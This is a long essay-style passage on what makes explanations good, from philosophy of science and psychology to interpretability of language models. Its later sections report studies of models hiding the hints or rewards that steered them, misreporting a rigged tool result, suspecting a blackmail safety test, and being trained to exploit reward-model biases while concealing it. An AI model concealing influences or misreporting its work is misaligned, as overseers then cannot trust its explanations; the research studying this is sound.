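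Scarlet and cyan do not cover every possibility, but Franklin-Hall argues that requiring the alternatives to do so would lead to explanations at too high a level. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone feeds it, tickles its chin or stimulates its cerebellum with electricity. The cause that covers the most possibilities is then "a red target or food or tickling or electrical stimulation". Scientists do not give explanations like this, and she says that explaining at such a high level induces "a kind of explanatory hypoxia". The equivalent explanation for the letter would be that the writer thought the line would hurt, or wanted to save paper, or slipped with her pen.

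Woodward accepted that scarlet and cyan were a counterexample and changed his condition. Under the new version, one explanation of an effect is better than another if it conveys more of what the effect depends on. "Red" is then the better explanation, because it also implies that the pigeon would respond to crimson but not to green. As for the long list of causes, he argues that colour and tickling are separate variables, since an experimenter can change either without the other. A blindfold would stop the pigeon from responding to red targets but not to tickling. An explanation that lumps the causes together leaves this out, so one that keeps them apart conveys more.

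These replies deal with both examples, but Woodward concedes that he has no general account of when to combine variables, and Franklin-Hall's complaint was that his theory needs stricter rules about them. His new condition also does not rank "red" above the complete list of shades. Franklin-Hall wanted a reason to prefer higher-level explanations that would apply even to someone with unlimited time and memory, and the condition does not provide one. But people's time and memory are limited, so when two answers both show what an act depended on, people have good reason to want the one they can follow.

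### The straightforward explanation of a neural network

Putnam could only imagine a complete particle-level account of his peg, but a developer can record every step by which a neural network produces an output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the straightforward explanation. For a network *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *y*, it is the full trace of the calculation, including every weight and operation the network uses, and it is a formal proof that *f(x) = y*. For the network at the fruit stall and a purchase of three apples and one orange, it reads:

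*3 + 1 = 4*

*3 − 1 = 2*

*(2 × 4) + (0 × 2) = 8*

These lines prove that the price is €8. They do not state that the price is always twice the number of pieces of fruit, or that the result of the subtraction never matters, but a reader can work out both here. A reader has no hope of working out such patterns from the arithmetic of a language model with eight billion weights, which performs about sixteen billion multiplications and additions for every word or piece of a word it processes.

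In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) rate the straightforward explanation, a trace of the network's computation, on the qualities that philosophers of science look for. The trace meets all four of their conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation, and it is accurate, precise and consistent. But it compresses nothing, treats every input separately and uses no general principle. It is also easy to vary, because a small change to a single weight usually doesn't change the network's behaviour. In Yablo's terms, the trace is far too specific, since most of its numbers could have been slightly different without changing the output.

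They also criticize it for making no new predictions, which is true of the trace for a single input. Someone with all the weights can predict what the network will do with any input, but only by running it, and she won't understand it any better afterwards.

### Marr's three levels

"It was shortening the letter" is a much higher-level account of the language model's edit than sixteen billion operations per word, and other answers lie in between. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) held that a full understanding of an information-processing system requires three levels of analysis:

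- The computational level covers what problem the system solves, and why.
- The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that gets from one to the other.
- The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

For the fruit stall, the problem is to charge €2 for each piece of fruit, the procedure is to add the numbers of apples and oranges and then double the total, and the implementation is electrical activity in a chip. A network that doubled each number before adding them would solve the same problem by a different procedure.

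Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, use the three levels to show what is puzzling about language models. Engineers understand the chips, the software specifies an exact series of matrix multiplications, and developers chose the training objective. Yet the models have abilities that nobody predicted from these facts, even though the facts seem to cover everything at all three levels.

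Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead classify the matrix multiplications as part of the implementation. This makes the situation less puzzling, because what people lack is then most of the algorithmic level, of which the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin is a small piece. Woodward's view suggests a way to decide between the two classifications. He thinks that to talk of levels is only to claim that some details are irrelevant given others. If any set of multiplications that took the model from Dallas to Texas to Austin would have produced the same answer, then the particular multiplications are implementation for someone who asks why it said "Austin".

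An answer at the computational level can be too high-level. "Because it predicts the next word" has the same fault as "because it was trained to", since it fits nearly everything a language model writes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn of the opposite risk, that researchers may collect low-level explanations without finding a way to build higher-level ones from them. They compare this to physics, where it is not generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics can be derived from particle physics.

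### Explanations that people can use

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, argue that looking inside a language model often yields no explanation that people can use. They imagine a clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. The staff use a score, and send anyone who gets 2 or more:

*score = 1 (abnormal heart tracing) + 1 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (over 65) − 1 (clear cause outside the heart)*

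Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A patient over 65 with an abnormal tracing scores 1.5. Then the blood test shows raised troponin, and the score rises to 2.5. When the physician asks why the patient now qualifies, the nurse mentions the tracing and the troponin. Her answer is proportional because without either one the score would have been 1.5, too low to qualify, but without the points for age it would still have been 2, which is enough.

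The clinic later adds a chatbot, which also recommends the specialist. The physician asks what it would recommend if the troponin were normal and everything else were the same, and it replies that this depends on the overall picture. It gives plausible reasons for its recommendation, but the staff cannot tell from them how a change in one test result would affect it.

Pafla and colleagues doubt that examining the model's internals would help the staff much. This requires experts and special tools, and it explains only part of what the model does. They also worry that researchers who group a model's units and name the groups will read their own concepts into the model and report them as discoveries.

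They use the Dallas study as their main example. The researchers chose the label "Texas" themselves, but they tested it by swapping in California, and the label could have failed that test. Interventions offer some protection against this mistake, though they cannot show that the researchers' grouping is the only good one.

The practical problem is harder to answer, because a physician cannot trace circuits between patients, and a list of active units would not tell her which test result to check again. But a developer repairing the chatbot has more time and different tools, and Pafla and colleagues accept that such methods can help with analysis and debugging. Their claim is about everyday use of open-ended chatbots. It is a good reason not to offer the physician a circuit diagram, but it does not imply that the developer should stop examining the chatbot's internals.

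### When to move down a level

Sometimes the higher-level answer fails instead. Suppose the writer starts striking out the last line of everything she writes, including shopping lists, and none of the reasons she offers makes sense of it. A scan finds a tumour pressing on her frontal lobe, and she stops after a surgeon removes it. The tumour explains the change, rather than anything she believed or wanted.

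Or suppose that two computers run the same language model on the same letter, with the randomness switched off. The first deletes the last line and the second prints gibberish. The prompt and the training were the same, so neither explains the difference. The cause is a fault in the second computer's memory that changed one bit of one weight. In a common 32-bit number format, changing a single bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Here the straightforward explanation is useful after all, because an engineer can compare the two traces and look for the first line where they differ.

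The way a model receives text can matter too. A program called a tokenizer splits text into pieces and replaces each with a number. Keller and Eisenmann mention a common type that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which become 359, 71 and 66291. Suppose a model answers that the word contains only one *p*. It would not help much to hear that the model was trying to count the letters. Both *p*s are inside the piece that became 66291, so the splitting is a likely cause of the mistake. A user could test this by typing the word with spaces between the letters, so that they are no longer grouped into larger pieces. If the model then counts correctly, that is good evidence that the splitting caused the mistake.

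In all these cases, a lower-level detail changes the outcome while the higher-level facts stay the same. This suggests testing an explanation by holding the higher-level factors fixed and varying the details beneath them. If the outcome does not change, the explanation should stay at the higher level. If it does, the explanation should go down only as far as the detail that changes it. The tumour's position and size may explain what the writer did, but listing its cells would be as excessive as listing the particles in the peg.

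The rule applies when someone wants to know why one thing happened rather than another. Someone who asks how seeing red makes a pigeon peck is asking about the mechanism, so the answer should describe the pigeon's eyes and brain, even if every red target makes it peck.

The rule is harder to apply to neural networks, because investigators often do not know what the higher-level factors are. Lindsey and colleagues could hold the step through Texas fixed only after using their replacement model to help find it. An investigator may need to do a lot of low-level work before giving a higher-level answer.

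## Explanations that convince but are false

Explanations of people's actions in terms of neurons often seem unsatisfying, but psychologists have found that mentioning the brain can make an explanation more appealing, even when the mention explains nothing. If people are that easily satisfied, their satisfaction may be weak evidence that an explanation is right.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of 18 psychological findings from −3 to +3. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", which makes people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions added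 that brain scans had linked the curse to circuits in the frontal lobe. This does not help explain the curse, because some part of the brain is involved in everything people do.

The researchers tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' average rating of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16 and hardly affected their ratings of good ones. It also swayed the students but not the experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when it was included.

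*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations mildly more convincing to laypeople. In the paper's own online study of 430 people, it raised ratings mostly among the less expert. But when 887 undergraduates in Göttingen rated explanations of the curse of knowledge from −2 to +2, the good explanation scored 0.83 on its own and only 0.28 with the neuroscience added. In the online study, ratings also varied about as much between the psychological findings being explained as between good and bad explanations, so results that rest on one or two examples may not generalise.

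Mentioning neuroscience makes an explanation more satisfying even without technical vocabulary, since "brain scans" works as well as "fMRI imaging". *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015) found that longer explanations are also more satisfying, but that neuroscience has an effect separate from length.

In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested whether irrelevant detail from any lower-level science makes an explanation more convincing. They ranked six sciences from highest to lowest level: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. They then wrote good and bad explanations of findings in each science, with and without an irrelevant detail from the science below. One finding was that male anole lizards bob their heads faster when another male is nearby. The good explanation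 was that the males are defending territory and the bobbing is a threat. The bad one was that males often bob their heads in the mating season. The irrelevant detail was that aggression is associated with testosterone. The researchers kept all versions of an explanation within four words of each other in length.

The 259 participants rated explanations with the lower-level detail 1.26 on average and those without it 1.04. Good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53, a difference more than five times as large. The extra detail raised ratings most clearly in psychology. It lowered them in social science, where explanations that mentioned psychology scored 0.90 and the others 1.13.

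The same researchers published a journal article on the question in 2016. According to Ammerman, who described it for their university, people preferred explanations with lower-level detail across all the sciences, whether the explanations were good or bad. Later attempts to repeat the result have failed. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that used similar and sometimes identical materials and did not find the effect. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records another failure from 2023. That attempt also found no clear preference for good explanations over bad ones, so it may not have been sensitive enough to detect a smaller effect.

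If the 2016 result is right, it complicates the claim that low-level answers leave people dissatisfied, but doesn't contradict it. Participants read an ordinary explanation with or without a lower-level detail, and never had to choose between a person's reason and a list of her neurons. The writer's brother might like hearing that her frontal lobe was active when she thought of him, and still object if he were told nothing else. But the result makes it harder to treat people's dissatisfaction with neurons as an accurate sense of what is relevant. If they had such a sense, they would not have liked the bad explanation of the lizards better when it mentioned testosterone.

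### One cause or two

People also tend to be more satisfied by explanations that cite fewer causes. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked people to act as doctors to aliens. One alien, Treda, has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Participants weren't told how common the diseases were, and 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome as the most satisfying explanation. Of those, 17% said they chose it because it was simpler, 39% because one disease was enough, and 39% because it was more likely.

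The last group may well have been right, since one rare disease is usually more likely than two. In later experiments, Lombrozo therefore told people how common each disease was. If 2% of aliens have Tritchet's syndrome and 30% have each of the other two diseases, independently, then 9% have both of the others, which makes that pair four and a half times as likely as Tritchet's. People tended to choose the single disease until two diseases were about four times as likely. Those who chose the single disease when it was the less likely explanation also later overestimated how common it was.

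Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham’s Razor*, suggest that people make this mistake because they ignore the causes an explanation rules out. Their example is a museum clock that runs slow and skips hours. Either misplaced spring-plugs caused both problems, or worn gears caused one and a winding malfunction the other. Suppose each of these three faults is present in 80% of such clocks. The chance that a clock has only misplaced spring-plugs is then

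*0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032*

and the chance that it has only the other two faults is

*0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128*

The two-fault explanation is four times as likely. Someone who forgets about the absent faults will instead compare 0.8 with 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and choose the single fault. In three studies with 982 people, participants tended to reason this way, even when the explanations stated which faults were absent. They did so less when the absences helped produce the problem.

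People do not always prefer the simpler answer. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites studies in which people preferred longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that added an empty label for the thing being explained.

### Feeling that one understands

Most people think they know how a zipper works until they have to explain it. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked 16 graduate students to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 devices and other items. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of a few of them and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after they tried to answer a question that required the knowledge, such as how to pick a lock. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found little or no drop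 when people recounted a film's plot or described how to do something.

One cause they suggest is that people can see a device's parts and know what it does, and mistake this for knowing how it works. People could easily make the same mistake about a language model. A user who knows the model shortened the letter because she asked it to may feel she also knows how it chose the line.

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is an unreliable guide to whether an explanation is accurate. He attributed that sense partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem obvious to people who already know it. Someone who hears why the writer struck out the line may feel that he could have predicted the deletion, but a different explanation could have given him the same feeling.

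Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo offered a more favourable view in 2020. They argued that the qualities people value in explanations correspond to parts of Bayes' rule, which states how evidence should change the odds between two explanations:

*odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true ÷ its probability if the second is true)*

A preference for simplicity can affect how likely people think an explanation is before they consider the evidence, while a preference for explanations that fit the facts concerns how probable the evidence is under each explanation. People also value co-explanation, in which one answer accounts for several puzzles at once. This can be a good reason to favour an explanation, because facts that would otherwise be an odd coincidence may be likely to occur together if it is true.

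*What makes an explanation good enough?* (2021), a Santa Fe Institute account of their work, gives an example of how this can go wrong. Shortly after Timothy McVeigh bombed a building in Oklahoma City, police arrested him for driving without a licence plate and having a loaded gun in the car. Some people could not believe that a criminal mastermind would be so careless, and concluded that he was a scapegoat for an elite conspiracy. Suppose the conspiracy would make these facts 50 times as likely as the ordinary account does, but was 10,000 times less likely to begin with. The ordinary account would still be 200 times as likely as the conspiracy. DeDeo says that conspiracy theorists have "a lopsided aesthetic", because they give too much weight to one quality of a good explanation. The cousin's story about the last word is attractive in a similar way, because it connects the deletion with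 every quarrel the writer and her brother ever had.

Trout's view is compatible with Wojtowicz and DeDeo's. Each quality may count in an explanation's favour, even though feeling satisfied doesn't show whether a person has weighed the qualities correctly. Satisfaction is evidence for an explanation only if true explanations satisfy people more often than the false ones they encounter. The experiments with neuroscience don't settle whether they do. People usually rated the bad explanations lower, but those were mostly circular or empty, and it is easier to notice that an explanation is empty than that a detailed and coherent one is false.

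### People explaining their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own behaviour. In one experiment, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of people chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone who was asked whether it might have influenced them said no.

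Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only read or heard about a situation often guessed the same causes that participants reported, and concluded that both groups were applying the same common-sense theories. On this view, people often explain their own acts correctly, but only because these theories are often right.

Critics have questioned how much these experiments show. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson often expected people to report a difference between two experimental conditions when each person had been in only one. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right and compared each pair with the best so far. If they tended to favour the newer pair when they could see no difference, they would choose the right-hand pair most often. A shopper who said that this pair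 seemed slightly better might then have reported her last comparison correctly, without knowing why she favoured that pair.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) led people to give explanations that could not be right. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. In 3 of 15 trials, they used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead. People detected at most 26% of the swaps, and otherwise explained a choice they had not made. One participant mentioned liking earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

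This effect, choice blindness, shows that an account can come easily and sound sincere without describing the original choice, but it doesn't show that people never know their reasons. Some participants may have been describing the face in front of them, and choices between strangers' faces matter little to most people. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with an interviewer who helped some participants recall the moment of choosing in detail before they gave their reasons. They detected 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% for the other participants. So people may be able to recall more about how they chose than they normally do.

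### How a language model describes its own arithmetic

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model," which traces the route from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also examines how the model adds 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the total. The other worked out only the last digit, using features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Combining the estimate with the last digit, 5, gave 95.

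When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contained many explanations of carrying, while its own method developed during training without any written description.

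The model's account correctly justifies the answer, which is enough for a user who only wants to check that 95 is right. But it is false as a description of how the model got the answer, and it could mislead someone who wants to predict the model's mistakes. A person who carries correctly can add numbers of any length, whereas combining an estimate with a last digit may fail when the estimate is not close enough.

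Like the participants with the swapped photographs, the model gave the explanation that most people would expect. In people, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons is called confabulation. Researchers also use the term for language models, although it is less clear what sincerity would mean for a model.

Models may have some access to their own activity. In experiments published in 2025, Jack Lindsey added the representation of a concept to a model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. He also inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write the word. The model usually called it an accident. But if he had also added the word's representation to the model's earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it.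 Whether it accepted the word therefore depended partly on its earlier activity and not only on the text, even though the reason it gave was false.

### What a chain of thought leaves out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a chain of thought, which comes before the answer, has the same problem as an explanation given afterwards. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model changed its answer to A when the hint appeared, the hint had probably influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

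"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" reports how often models acknowledged a hint in the prompt when they had used it to answer a question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The paper also describes training a model in settings where hints pointed to wrong answers that earned a reward. The model learned to take the hinted answer more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

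These figures are out of date, because developers have replaced both models several times, but unmentioned influences have turned up in later models too. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to its instructions that awarded a small reward for even numbers, it almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and its answers never mentioned the reward. The result changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the publicly available version of the model.

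In another case, Opus 4.6 misreported what had happened. A user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that ran code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which would have satisfied someone who checked only the arithmetic.

### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated both cases with a tool that doesn't depend on the model's own account. As a language model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. A natural language autoencoder translates an activation into a few short paragraphs. It has two parts, and both begin as copies of the model under study:

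1. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation.

Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

*FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean)*

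Suppose three activations consisted of one number each, 2, 4 and 9, and the reconstructor returned 3, 4 and 7. Its squared errors are 1, 0 and 4, which add up to 5. The mean of the originals is 5, and their squared distances from it are 9, 1 and 16, which add up to 26. The FVE is therefore 1 − 5/26, or about 0.81. The real autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A good score doesn't guarantee that a description is true, or even that people can read it. The two parts could in principle develop a private code. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so any such code carries little of the information.

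The descriptions read like interpretations partly because, before its main training, the verbalizer learns from summaries written by another Claude model. That model was asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a text. The researchers acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". So the fact that a description sounds like an insight into the model's thinking is no reason to trust it more.

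Descriptions also contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough for this to be a test of individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the descriptions became more informative.

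Claims about what a model believes are harder to check than claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. One safety test examines whether a model resorts to blackmail after learning that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not, and its reasoning in one run contained no suspicion that the scenario was a test. However, the autoencoder's description of the model's activity included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth to compare this description with, because "the model's true belief is unobservable".

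They instead tested whether such descriptions appear more often when the model should be more likely to suspect a test:

- They compared test transcripts with ordinary use. The descriptions suggested suspicion in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of them about designing tests. They did so in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion.
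- They strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested. Signs of suspicion in the descriptions rose and fell accordingly.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic. An exam question about a chemical compound, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Signs of suspicion stayed the same or fell on every test, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

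These results support using the descriptions to compare situations. The second result is weaker than it looks, because adding a representation of being tested to the activations and then finding it there is partly a test of the method for reading activations. In the first and third, the descriptions might be tracking how much a text resembles a test, whether or not the model concludes that it is one. Unexpectedly, the model voiced suspicion on the blackmail test more often than the descriptions showed it. The researchers had sampled only 50 words or word pieces from each long response, but even the descriptions next to an openly voiced suspicion did not mention it. The researchers warn against reading a score of 20% as the model's degree of belief.

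Interventions give better evidence. For the odd-number request, the researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward. They used the reconstructor to turn this edit into a change in the model's activity, which they applied at a single point in the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change, so the description had captured something about the reward that influenced the choice. For the rigged tool, the descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer, and a separate analysis of which features influenced the output supported this.

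### What a self-report is evidence of

Suppose a user asks the language model why it cut the last line of the letter, and it replies that the line would have hurt her brother. This reply shows that the model can give a reason people find plausible. It is evidence of what caused the cut only if the model would probably have given a different reason had the cause been different. In the developer's experiments, the model cut the abrupt line whether it was hurtful or kind, so the explanation is false.

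What a self-report includes can be much stronger evidence than what it leaves out. Suppose a model mentions a hint in 25% of the cases in which the hint influenced it, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and in 1% of the cases in which it did not. Suppose also that the hint influences half of its answers. The probabilities are then:

| Chain of thought | Probability that the hint influenced the answer |
|---|---|
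| Mentions the hint | 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.01) ≈ 96% |
| Does not mention it | 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.99) ≈ 43% |

If a chain of thought mentions the hint, the hint almost certainly influenced the answer, but if it doesn't, the probability of influence only falls from 50% to 43%. A developer who sees no mention of the hint has therefore learned very little about whether it mattered. These numbers would change if training rewarded the model for mentioning hints, since it might then mention hints that had no influence.

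The developer can use an observer, as Nisbett and Wilson did, to test whether the model's self-report adds anything to an outsider's guess. She can show the letter and the edit to a second model and ask why the first model cut the line. If the second model's answers predict the results of her experiments just as well, the first model's report contains no special self-knowledge. It may still be right, as common sense about people often is.

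Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that asking a model about its actions afterwards lets it draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, including ones that played no part in what it did. This approach also relies on the model to answer honestly. They tested their autoencoder on the model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. AI agents investigating the model could identify the root cause of its behaviour with only the autoencoder and ordinary conversation, without seeing its training data. The agents typically got the model to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then found descriptions of its activity that mentioned known biases of reward models.

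Nobody can edit the writer's activations, but other evidence can support her explanation. If she told her friend she was worried about hurting her brother before anyone asked about the deletion, she didn't invent the worry to explain it. If she has also kept abrupt but kind endings in other letters, that is better evidence for her explanation than her confidence in it.

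## Whether AI systems have reasons that explain what they do

If a user asks why the language model cut the last line of the letter, a developer might answer that it was trying to shorten the letter and judged that line the least useful. This has the form of a reason-giving explanation, and people often explain software this way. But an agent acts for a reason only if it takes some consideration to count in favour of the act, and philosophers dispute whether a language model can do that. Much of the debate therefore starts with the easier question of when it helps to treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals.

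### Three ways to predict a system

Daniel Dennett took up this question in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do, and called them stances:

- The *physical stance* uses the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics.
- The *design stance* uses what the system's parts are for, and assumes that they work. A mechanic with a diagram of a chainsaw can predict what it will do without calculating the forces between its atoms.
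- The *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those goals, given those beliefs.

*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli 2022) works through Dennett's favourite example, a chess computer. The computer may have 20 or 30 legal moves. An observer who assumes that it wants to win can rank them from wisest to most foolish and expect it to play one of the top four. She could predict the move more accurately by tracing the program's code or the current in the computer's chips, but this would take far more work than it is worth.

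Dennett counted something as an intentional system if people can usefully predict it in this way across many situations. He held that there is no further question about whether such a system really has beliefs.

### Patterns that a perfect predictor would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians much cleverer than us might predict everything people do from physics alone. They would have no use for beliefs, so beliefs might seem to exist only for less clever observers. Dennett replied in "True Believers" that anyone who never takes the higher stances misses something real, as *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* reports. Suppose a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares. The Martians can predict each movement of his fingers and each vibration of his vocal cords, but they may not see that countless other movements and sounds would have placed the same order and had the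 same effect on the market.

This resembles the problem with the particle-level account of Putnam's peg. A Martian could predict every voltage in the computer that edits the letter and still not notice that the request "trim this a little" would have led to the same cut as "make it shorter".

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made the claim more precise. Listing the colour of every dot in a picture of 900 black and white dots, arranged in ten rows of ninety, takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few dots out of place, it is shorter to describe the bars and list the exceptions. If describing the bars takes 100 bits and each exception takes another 10, a picture with nine exceptions takes 190 bits. One with 80 exceptions takes 900, which saves nothing, although a more efficient code might still be shorter. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is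 shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has found it.

His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off in steps. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. Anyone can use this rule to predict the whole grid perfectly. Some groups of cells travel across the grid, and in principle one could build a computer out of these groups and program it to play chess. An observer who recognised the chess player could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or a stray group of cells might break the machine.

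Dennett argued that such patterns do have effects. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to the people who see it affects the crowd more reliably than changing its colour or typeface. In interventionist terms, the belief produced by the sign is a cause of the crowd.

Critics doubt that compression is enough to make beliefs real. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs must also be structures in the brain, written in a kind of internal language. Engel (1995) objects in *Le patternalisme de Dennett* that Dennett's notion of a pattern is too weak to show that beliefs are real, and that Dennett avoids saying exactly how the intentional level relates to physical ones.

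Dennett himself accepted the awkward consequence that there may be no deeper fact that makes one interpretation of a person true and another false. Two people might attribute different beliefs to the same woman, Ella, and predict her behaviour equally well for many years, yet disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself. Dennett thought there might be no such fact even if one of them turned out to be right about that. Anyone who applies his view to a machine must accept that two incompatible accounts of its goals could be equally good.

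### When intentional explanations are the best available

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, accepts Dennett's method but not his definition. He thinks that if we cannot explain a system well without treating it as an agent, that is evidence that it is one, but not what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it is not what makes them able to.

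List holds that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from and has causal control over what it does. An intentional explanation already assumes that the agent had options, which helps it answer contrastive questions such as why a self-driving car went through a junction instead of stopping. Causal control requires the system's goals and representations to make a difference to its actions. For a person who raises her arm to vote, two things must be true:

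1. Without the intention to vote yes, she would not have raised her arm.
2. With that intention, she would also have raised it in other, similar circumstances.

For an AI system, the question is whether explaining what it does by its goals and representations is sometimes more informative than explaining it by its algorithm. List leaves open whether any current system meets all his conditions, but he offers a way to find out.

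Zerilli asks the more practical question of what someone needs to know to judge whether a machine's decision was justified. If a town council bans tall buildings, residents ask for the considerations that persuaded its members, not for scans of their brains. Zerilli thinks machines doing similar work should normally have to meet the same standard. An intentional explanation is often sufficient if it is brief and predicts the system's decisions well. He claims only that some of a machine's states play the same role in explanation as beliefs do, not that machines literally have beliefs.

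One of his examples is a network that learned to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. The explanation "It took snow as a sign of a wolf" lets us predict its mistakes and see why its answer was unjustified, without mentioning its weights. He also imagines a program that rates prisoners as high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness. Anyone who knows the rule can predict that an 18-year-old whose offence scores 7 will get a low risk rating, and can object to the rule if it seems unfair.

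However, an explanation can predict decisions well without identifying their causes. Suppose the program uses criminal history and age, which are correlated with race in its data, but has no information about race. An explanation that cites race might predict its ratings accurately. Zerilli accepts that this explanation would be somewhat misleading but thinks it could still be valuable, since it would point to a correlation that matters. It would still misstate what the program relied on, because changing only a prisoner's recorded race would not change his rating.

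Zerilli also assumed that the systems he discussed were too simple to have deceptive motives. That assumption is reasonable for a program that rates prisoners but riskier for language models, because researchers have trained one to exploit reward models' biases and conceal that it was doing so.

### When the language outruns the evidence

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers thought they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. But when he recorded all of Nim's exchanges with his trainers and analysed them statistically, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repetitive demand for an orange.

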